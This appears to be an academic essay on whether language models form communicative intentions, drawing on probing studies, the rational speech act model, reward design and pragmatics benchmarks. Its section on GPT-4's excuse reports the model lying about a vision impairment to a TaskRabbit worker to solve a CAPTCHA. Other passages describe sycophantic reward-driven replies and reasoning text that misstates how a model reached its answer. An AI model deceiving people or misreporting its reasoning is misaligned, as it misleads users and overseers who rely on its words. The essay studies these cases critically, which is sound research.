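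Feng and colleagues (2024) studied how a network represents which concepts go together. They trained one probe to find names in the network's activations, another to find countries, and a third to detect which name belonged with which country. Together, the probes could recover the claim that Greg lives in Italy from a text that also mentioned other people and countries. The network apparently links "Greg" and "Italy" by giving them matching values in one part of its activations. This is much closer to a proposition than a list of active words is, and a similar method might show that a model represents the 9.15, and not some other train, as late. But the probes recover claims that are true in the situation the text describes, and do not show what the model will do with those claims.

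Chalmers wants his logs to cover "generalized" attitudes, which do not require a mind. In this sense, even a thermostat may represent a room as being at 60 degrees and have the goal of bringing it to 70. Researchers can therefore start logging without first settling whether AI systems have minds. But an entry marked "goal" would not show that a model had a communicative intention of the kind Grice described, since a thermostat may have a goal in this sense and presumably has no such intention.

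### What planning shows about intention

On the standard account of human speech, the message comes first and determines which words compete. In the couplet, the candidate rhymes came first. "Grab it" activated "rabbit" and "habit", and the model then wrote a line that could end with one of them. There is no sign that it had settled on content about hunger before it had a rhyme. This is still a legitimate kind of planning, and people who write greeting card verses often work the same way. The couplet is strong evidence that models sometimes prepare words beyond the next token, but it doesn't show that they start from a message.

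The question about spiders is a better case, since the network has to identify which animal the question is about before it can find the number of legs. The answer therefore depends on content that the model has not put into words. But that content is an intermediate result, and a pocket calculator also computes intermediate results without intending to tell anybody anything.

Even a person can have a whole sentence ready without intending to communicate it. Somebody reciting a poem to herself in the shower knows how the next line will end, and may know what it says, but she isn't telling anyone. Once a court interpreter has heard a witness say in French that the train was late, she knows what her English sentence will say before she has chosen between "late" and "delayed". If she says "early" by mistake, she will correct herself. She wants the court to understand what the witness said, but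 not necessarily to believe it, and she may think he is lying. Someone who could read only the planned proposition in her brain couldn't tell whether she wanted the court to believe it or only to know that the witness had said it.

### Reasoning written before the reply

One place to look for the message is the text that a reasoning model writes before its reply. Suppose a model checks a live timetable and writes that the 9.15 has not arrived and that the passenger should know it is late. It then replies, "The train is delayed." The reasoning text expresses a proposition before the reply begins. The model could have written "late" instead of "delayed" after the same reasoning text, but a different text would probably have led to a different claim.

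There is some evidence that models use such text to carry content. When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the lens directions, a model's performance on school mathematics problems fell much less if it wrote out its reasoning than if it answered directly. They suggest that the model relies less on holding intermediate results internally when it writes them down. This agrees with Bigelow and colleagues' finding that a name in GPT-3.5's reasoning could determine its final answer.

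If a model's reply follows the reasoning written before it, the model will behave much like the earlier planning machine, even though it writes one token at a time. In that case, forcing the reply to begin with "It's" will not change what it claims about the train. An experimenter could test this by forcing different openings after the same reasoning text.

But the reasoning text also comes from a series of draws. If one draw produced "late" and another would have produced "on time", the reply only passes on an earlier random result. Writing the reasoning first separates the claim from its final wording, but it does not by itself give the model a reason to make that claim. Whether the model has one depends on how the reasoning text is connected to the train. A station employee might write "9.15 not in" on her hand and read it when she makes an announcement. The note can serve as her message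 because she wrote it after looking at the platform and would have written something else if the train had been there. A model's reasoning text could serve the same purpose if the model reliably writes what the timetable shows, but not if it reads the same timetable and writes "late" on seven runs out of ten.

Reasoning text may also misdescribe how a model reached its answer. Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths, one of which estimates the total at about 92 while another works out that the last digit is 5. When they asked how it had got 95, it described the method children learn at school, including carrying the 1. The model gave this explanation after answering, but they warn that reasoning written before an answer often misrepresents the internal process too. This is a serious problem for anyone who treats the text as a record of the model's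 reasons, but less of a problem for the idea that the text carries a message, because the note on the employee's hand doesn't record how she found out about the train either.

The reasoning text might even include the sentence "I want the passenger to know that her train is late." A model can write such a sentence for a character in a story, so the sentence alone doesn't show that the model has the communicative intention it describes. It would be better evidence if the model then acted accordingly. If the passenger replied, "Good, so I have time for a coffee before the 9.15 leaves on schedule," a model with that intention should tell her again, in different words, that the train is late.

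## Whether models aim at effects on a reader

Correcting the passenger's mistake would take more than planning the words. A network can select "delayed" whether or not anyone will read it, but someone who wants to correct a listener must consider what the listener believes. Grice also requires that the listener's recognition of the speaker's aim help bring about the intended effect.

### A speaker who allows for a listener

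The rational speech act model, which the psychologists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman introduced in 2012, describes mathematically a speaker who chooses words for their effect on a listener. *Pragmatics beyond humans* (Gvoždiak, 2025) describes its three parts. A literal listener considers only what the words mean. A pragmatic speaker chooses words by estimating how that listener will interpret them, and weighs this against the effort of saying them. A pragmatic listener infers what such a speaker probably meant.

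Researchers often study this with a reference game. *Computational models of pragmatic reasoning* (Tsvilodub, Carcassi and Franke, 2026) describes it as a task for two people who see the same set of things. The speaker knows which one is the target and has to describe it so that the listener can pick it out.

Suppose three trains are standing at the station: a red express, a red local train and a blue local train. The employee wants the passenger to board a particular one. A literal listener who hears "the red train" gives each red train a probability of one half. If s is the train the employee means, u a description, L₀(s | u) the probability that the literal listener picks s, and C(u) the effort of saying u, then the employee chooses her description with probability

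P(u | s) = exp(α[ln L₀(s | u) − C(u)]) / Σᵥ exp(α[ln L₀(s | v) − C(v)])

The number α measures how strongly she favours the best description. With α = 1 and no difference in effort, the probabilities are as follows.

| Train she means | "the red train" | "the blue train" | "the express" | "the local train" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red express | 0.33 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Red local | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
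| Blue local | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.33 |

She could also say "the red local train", which fits only one train but takes an extra word. If the penalty for that word is 0.2, she uses the longer description for the red local 45 per cent of the time, or 78 per cent if α is 4. Once the penalty rises above ln 2, or about 0.69, it outweighs the gain in certainty, and each short description becomes more likely than the long one.

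A passenger who knows how the employee chooses descriptions can learn more than the words convey. If the employee can use only the four short descriptions, a passenger who hears "the red train" can reason that someone who meant the express would probably have said so. If all three trains were equally likely beforehand, the probability of the red local is now 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33), or 0.6. An employee who counts on this reasoning is relying on the passenger to work out what the employee is trying to convey, which comes close to Grice's third clause. But the game measures only whether the passenger identifies the right train, not whether she believes what the employee tells her about it.

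The employee's formula is also softmax, with α in place of 1/T, but her scores include a term for what the listener will conclude, which a language model's scores lack. The numbers the network computes from the text could still carry information about a reader.

A network trained on thousands of these employees' announcements could learn to write "the express" two times in three without working out what any passenger would understand. Telling it apart from an employee would require an unusual passenger, such as one who can't distinguish red from blue. To her, "the red train" could mean any of three trains instead of two. An employee who allows for this, and who sticks to true descriptions, will call the red local "the local train" 60 per cent of the time instead of 50. A network that had only copied the usual habits would still call it that 50 per cent of the time.

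Gvoždiak thinks the rational speech act model suits language models better than Grice's theory, because it uses probabilities and optimisation instead of truth. But the match is less close than it looks, because the literal listener has to know which descriptions are true of which trains, and the employee starts with a train in mind and optimises the passenger's chance of finding it. Next-token training optimises the prediction of text, and doesn't measure whether a description is true or whether it helps a passenger find the train.

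### What post-training rewards

Post-training might supply what next-token prediction leaves out, since it scores whole replies. Someone who wants to convey that the 9.15 train is late should value "late" and "delayed" about equally, and "on time" not at all. Stone and Stojnić object that a reward model's scores need not follow this pattern. They imagine a sycophantic system that favours the word "yes". You ask it whether P or Q is right and add that you think it's P. The system replies "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right.

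However, some post-training scores what an answer claims. In *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) mention that Google post-trained its Gemma 3 models partly with machine feedback on mathematics and feedback from running code. In the simplest scheme of this kind, a program awards a point if the model's final answer matches the known one, regardless of how the rest is worded.

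Applied to the five replies about the train, such a scheme would award r = 1 to each of the three that call it late, if it is late, and r = 0 to the other two. Engineers often add a penalty for moving far from the network's earlier probabilities. With a penalty of strength β, in its standard form, the highest-scoring set of probabilities is

p′(u) = p(u) exp(r(u) / β) / Σᵥ p(v) exp(r(v) / β)

If β is 0.5, the probability of calling the train late rises from 0.7 to 0.945, while the odds of "The train is late" against "The train is delayed" stay at five to three. This reward is the same for paraphrases but differs between claims. Stone and Stojnić say that nothing guarantees this.

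Their argument therefore doesn't hold for every kind of post-training, though it still applies to the many conversations in which no program can check the answer. Rewarding a correct answer also differs from rewarding the model for telling somebody something, because the reply earns the reward even if nobody reads it.

Stone and Stojnić also distinguish optimising from committing oneself. They cite theories, including the philosopher Michael Bratman's, on which someone who forms an intention then considers only the options that fit it, even if she misses a better one. For example, an employee who has decided to send a passenger on the 9.30 train looks up its platform and stops comparing that train with the 9.45. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, steers a chatbot towards whatever choices earn the most reward, and Stone and Stojnić find it unclear whether this involves commitment to any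 particular outcome.

But most of this optimisation happens during training. When the passenger asks her question, an ordinary chatbot applies what it has learned rather than searching for the highest-scoring reply. What it has learned could include a tendency to stick to plans. Training might well reward that tendency, since a coding agent that redesigned its program at every step would never finish. The evidence that models stick to plans is mixed. Bigelow and colleagues found that a single token could redirect GPT-3.5's answer halfway through, whereas the models that Wang and colleagues tested often returned to their usual answer after the researchers inserted a different one.

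Stone and Stojnić also worry that rewards reflect the reactions of raters, not those of the current reader. Raters respond to many things besides whether they understood or believed a reply. Researchers also still disagree about whether chatbots keep track of people's beliefs or rely on superficial cues.

Pooled ratings can still teach a model to respond to an individual reader. If many raters with different opinions all prefer replies that agree with them, their ratings reward agreement with whoever is asking. To agree with a user, a sycophantic model has to detect what she thinks, so its reply depends on her beliefs. But the reply aims at her approval, and it can win that approval without her recognising any intention behind it.

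The train game suggests how a reward could at least partly reflect Grice's condition about recognition. Engineers could score a description by how likely a listener is to recover the intended meaning after reasoning about why the speaker chose those words. Ordinary ratings don't measure this, but a model could in principle be optimised for it.

### Choosing a clue for somebody else

*On the Same Wavelength?* (2025) describes an experiment with a simpler version of such a score, using the party game Wavelength. The speaker sees a target number on a scale between two opposites, such as hot (0) and cold (100), and gives a clue of at most a few words. The listener then guesses the number. For a target of 75, one possible clue is "early winter". The researchers used 50 pairs of opposites with two targets each.

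They asked Qwen3 32B, an open model, for clues either directly or after some written reasoning. In a further version of each method, they generated 32 candidate clues and had a program reweight them by the model's own guesses as a listener:

P(u | s) ∝ P_speaker(u | s) × P_listener(s | u)

Here s is the target number and u the clue. The researchers then measured how far listeners' guesses were from the target on average.

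| Source of the clue | Error with human listeners | Error with Qwen3 32B as listener |
|---|---|---|
| Model, asked directly | 15.48 | 14.39 |
| Model, asked directly, with reweighting | 11.92 | 7.66 |
| Model, after written reasoning | 14.23 | 12.25 |
| Model, after written reasoning, with reweighting | 11.61 | 6.79 |
| People | 8.98 | 9.85 |

On the scale from short to long, with a target of 60, the model's direct clue was "jeans", and human listeners guessed 84 on average. After reweighting, the clue was "novella", and they guessed 49.

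Reweighting should have helped much less if the model had already been choosing clues by how a listener would interpret them. The model had much of the knowledge it needed, since large models guessed nearly as well as people when they played the listener. But it did not fully use that knowledge to choose clues until the researchers' program applied it. When the model reasoned in writing, often comparing several clues, the error for human listeners fell by only a little over one point.

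The reweighted clues did better than the human clues when Qwen3 32B was the listener, but not when people were. The human clues had an advantage, because the researchers had collected several for each target and kept the one that listeners understood best. Even so, a speaker who chooses words by how she would understand them herself is only partly allowing for her audience.

Tsvilodub and colleagues divide the work in a similar way. In their reference game, a language model proposes descriptions of the target and judges which of the other things each description also fits. A conventional program then counts how many of those things each description rules out, and requests more detail until only the target is left or five rounds have passed. Across this game and two other tasks, the models were good at proposing alternatives but less reliable at judging them by theoretical rather than intuitive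 standards. In both studies, the researchers supplied the meaning to convey and built the comparison between descriptions into the surrounding program.

### Understanding what other people mean

Other experiments put the model in the listener's position. An implicature is something a speaker suggests without saying it. Suppose Bo asks Aya whether he can help, and she says she thinks Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks. She is suggesting that Bo could buy them. If she adds that Cai must have got round to it by now, she cancels the suggestion.

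In *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models*, Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues (2026) collected 271 implicatures, each with a remark that cancels it. They asked models whether the suggested claim was true, before and after the cancelling remark. A model counted as recognising an implicature if it gave "true" a higher probability than "false", and as recognising the cancellation if the probability of "true" then fell. For comparison, people rated each claim's likelihood on a seven-point scale. The table gives the share of items that people and the best model for each test got right.

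| Test | People | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Implicature, invented dialogues | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Implicature, real conversations | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Cancellation, real conversations | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| Both, invented dialogues | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| Both, real conversations | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, whose reasoning version scored best on implicatures in invented dialogues. In real conversations, every model except Llama 3.3 70B recognised implicatures less often than it would have by guessing.

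Models did better at inferring "not all" from "some", and one matched the perfect human score. But two models still got every item right when the researchers removed the speaker's remark and asked only whether the claim was true. Their success on this kind of implicature may not depend at all on what the speaker said.

The comparison with people is slightly uneven. Human ratings counted as recognising an implicature if they were above the participants' own averages, whereas a model had to favour "true" outright. Those averages were probably fairly low, since half the items each person saw included a cancelling remark.

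In real conversations, GPT-5.4 kept its judgment after an irrelevant remark in 96 per cent of cases, but it passed the tests with strengthening and cancelling remarks in only 32 per cent. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues conclude that models are better at maintaining beliefs than at changing them. However, they estimated GPT-5.4's probabilities from ten answers per item, so a strengthening remark could not raise the estimate if the model had already answered "true" all ten times.

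Kunievsky and Evans ask whether a model's answers depend on what a user wants or on how the user puts it. They had models estimate quantities in areas such as transport and personal finance, varied the details of each question, and produced ten paraphrases of it by translating it through several languages and back into English. They then divided the variance of the answers v into three parts, where I is the user's intent and p the wording of the prompt:

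Var(v) = Var(E[v | I]) + E[Var(E[v | p] | I)] + E[Var(v | p)]

The first term measures how much the average answer changes with the intent. The second measures how much it changes with the wording when the intent stays the same, and the third measures the variation between answers to a single prompt. Differences in intent accounted for about 20 per cent of the variance in the two smallest models and about 50 per cent in the three larger ones. The larger models' answers also changed more with the wording.

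Kunievsky and Evans use "intent" in a less demanding sense than Grice does. For them, two prompts have the same intent if they call for the same distribution of answers. Asking a model to call a coin toss, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, therefore has the same intent as asking it whether a random number between −1 and 1 is positive, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. A calculator that accepted questions in English could score perfectly on this measure without registering why someone was asking.

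Even a perfect score on implicatures would show only that a model can tell what other people are implying, which someone can do without having anything to say to them. This ability also isn't necessary for having something to say. Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, mentions a two-year-old who says "want" while pointing at a cookie. The child would probably do badly on cancelled implicatures, but she is certainly trying to communicate something. The low scores matter in a more limited way, because a model that cannot foresee what a reader will conclude from a remark can hardly choose the remark to produce that conclusion.

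### GPT-4's excuse

GPT-4's message to a TaskRabbit worker in 2023 looks as if it was chosen for its effect on the reader. The claim about a vision impairment would have been useful only if the worker believed it.

Millière and Buckner generally doubt that language models have communicative intentions. They think such intentions are fairly definite and stable, fit with the speaker's other beliefs and goals, and are often part of larger intentions. For example, a philosophy lecturer may intend to explain an objection to utilitarianism as part of teaching her students. A language model, by contrast, will write as an expert on birds for one user and as a conspiracy theorist who thinks birds don't exist for another.

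They still find the excuse intriguing, because the model itself produced the deception as a step towards a goal that people had set. They think this might count against some versions of the claim that language models are intrinsically incapable of communicative intentions. They also call it an anecdote about a system that outsiders could not examine, and they ask for more systematic studies.

A lie would be good evidence here because lying has much of the structure Grice described. A liar hides her wish to mislead but has to make it obvious that she is telling the other person something, since he is supposed to believe it because she said it. But poor eyesight is the most obvious reason a person would need help with a CAPTCHA, so a network that had learned how people explain such requests might write the same sentence whatever the worker believed.

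One conversation can't separate these explanations, but several varied ones could. In one, the worker might say that he knows he is dealing with a program and doesn't mind, so the excuse would serve no purpose. In another, he might say that he helps robots but always sends customers with poor eyesight to a colleague, so the excuse would defeat the model's goal. If the model made the excuse only when it would help, the effect on the worker would seem to explain the message. If it made the excuse every time, a learned phrase would be the better explanation.

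The Wavelength experiment comes closer to this kind of control, because the researchers knew what each clue had to convey and measured what listeners took from it. But it did not test deception or any aim the model came up with on its own. Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues suggest letting a model continue a conversation and checking whether the continuation fits what the speakers have implied. They did not try this, because people would have had to assess every continuation.

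### Whether a model "says" anything

Leighton thinks one can describe what language models do without first settling questions about their intentions. On his view, whether a model "says" that Paris is the capital of France depends on one's theory of saying. Followers of Grice require a communicative intention. Other philosophers require causal links to the world, a function shaped by selection, or a role in people's reasoning. Leighton argues that all these theories start from the same idea, that people can take up an utterance, question it and have it corrected.

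Leighton objects to making communicative intentions a condition for using language at all, though he doesn't think Grice is wrong about deliberate assertion or deception. People exchange greetings without trying to produce beliefs. An official can pronounce a couple married because of her office, whatever her private intentions. If someone absent-mindedly scribbles "It's raining" on a piece of paper, a passer-by who finds it can still fetch an umbrella. In a chatbot conversation Leighton describes, the chatbot lists the sights of Paris, learns that the user meant Paris, Texas, and switches to a replica of the Eiffel Tower with a cowboy hat on top.

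Leighton nevertheless denies that chatbots own what they write. A chatbot told that it has named the wrong capital of Australia will apologise and correct itself, but it may repeat the mistake in a new conversation. He concludes that it adjusts to the norm of correcting errors without recognising itself as bound by it. Neither written reasoning nor a memory of past conversations would change his mind, since a system can retrieve an old statement without treating it as something it has to defend or withdraw. This test is demanding, because a person with severe amnesia might also repeat a mistake the next day, yet she could have been fully committed to what she said at the time.

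Leighton acknowledges that a strict follower of Grice can reply that the model is only an instrument of the person who prompts it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could add that people would act on the model's replies and correct them in the same way even if readers supplied all the meaning. The common core is also not obviously neutral, because philosophers who explain meaning by social practice think that taking up and correcting utterances gives them meaning, while followers of Grice think that people can do this only because speakers already mean something. Leighton also writes that most parties agree that language models lack mental states and agency. Cappelen and Dever deny that models lack them, and Goldstein and Levinstein treat much of the question as open.

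Even if he is right about the verb "say", it doesn't follow that communicative intentions depend on the theory one adopts. Whether GPT-4 would have dropped its excuse if the worker hadn't minded helping a robot doesn't depend on which theory of saying is correct.
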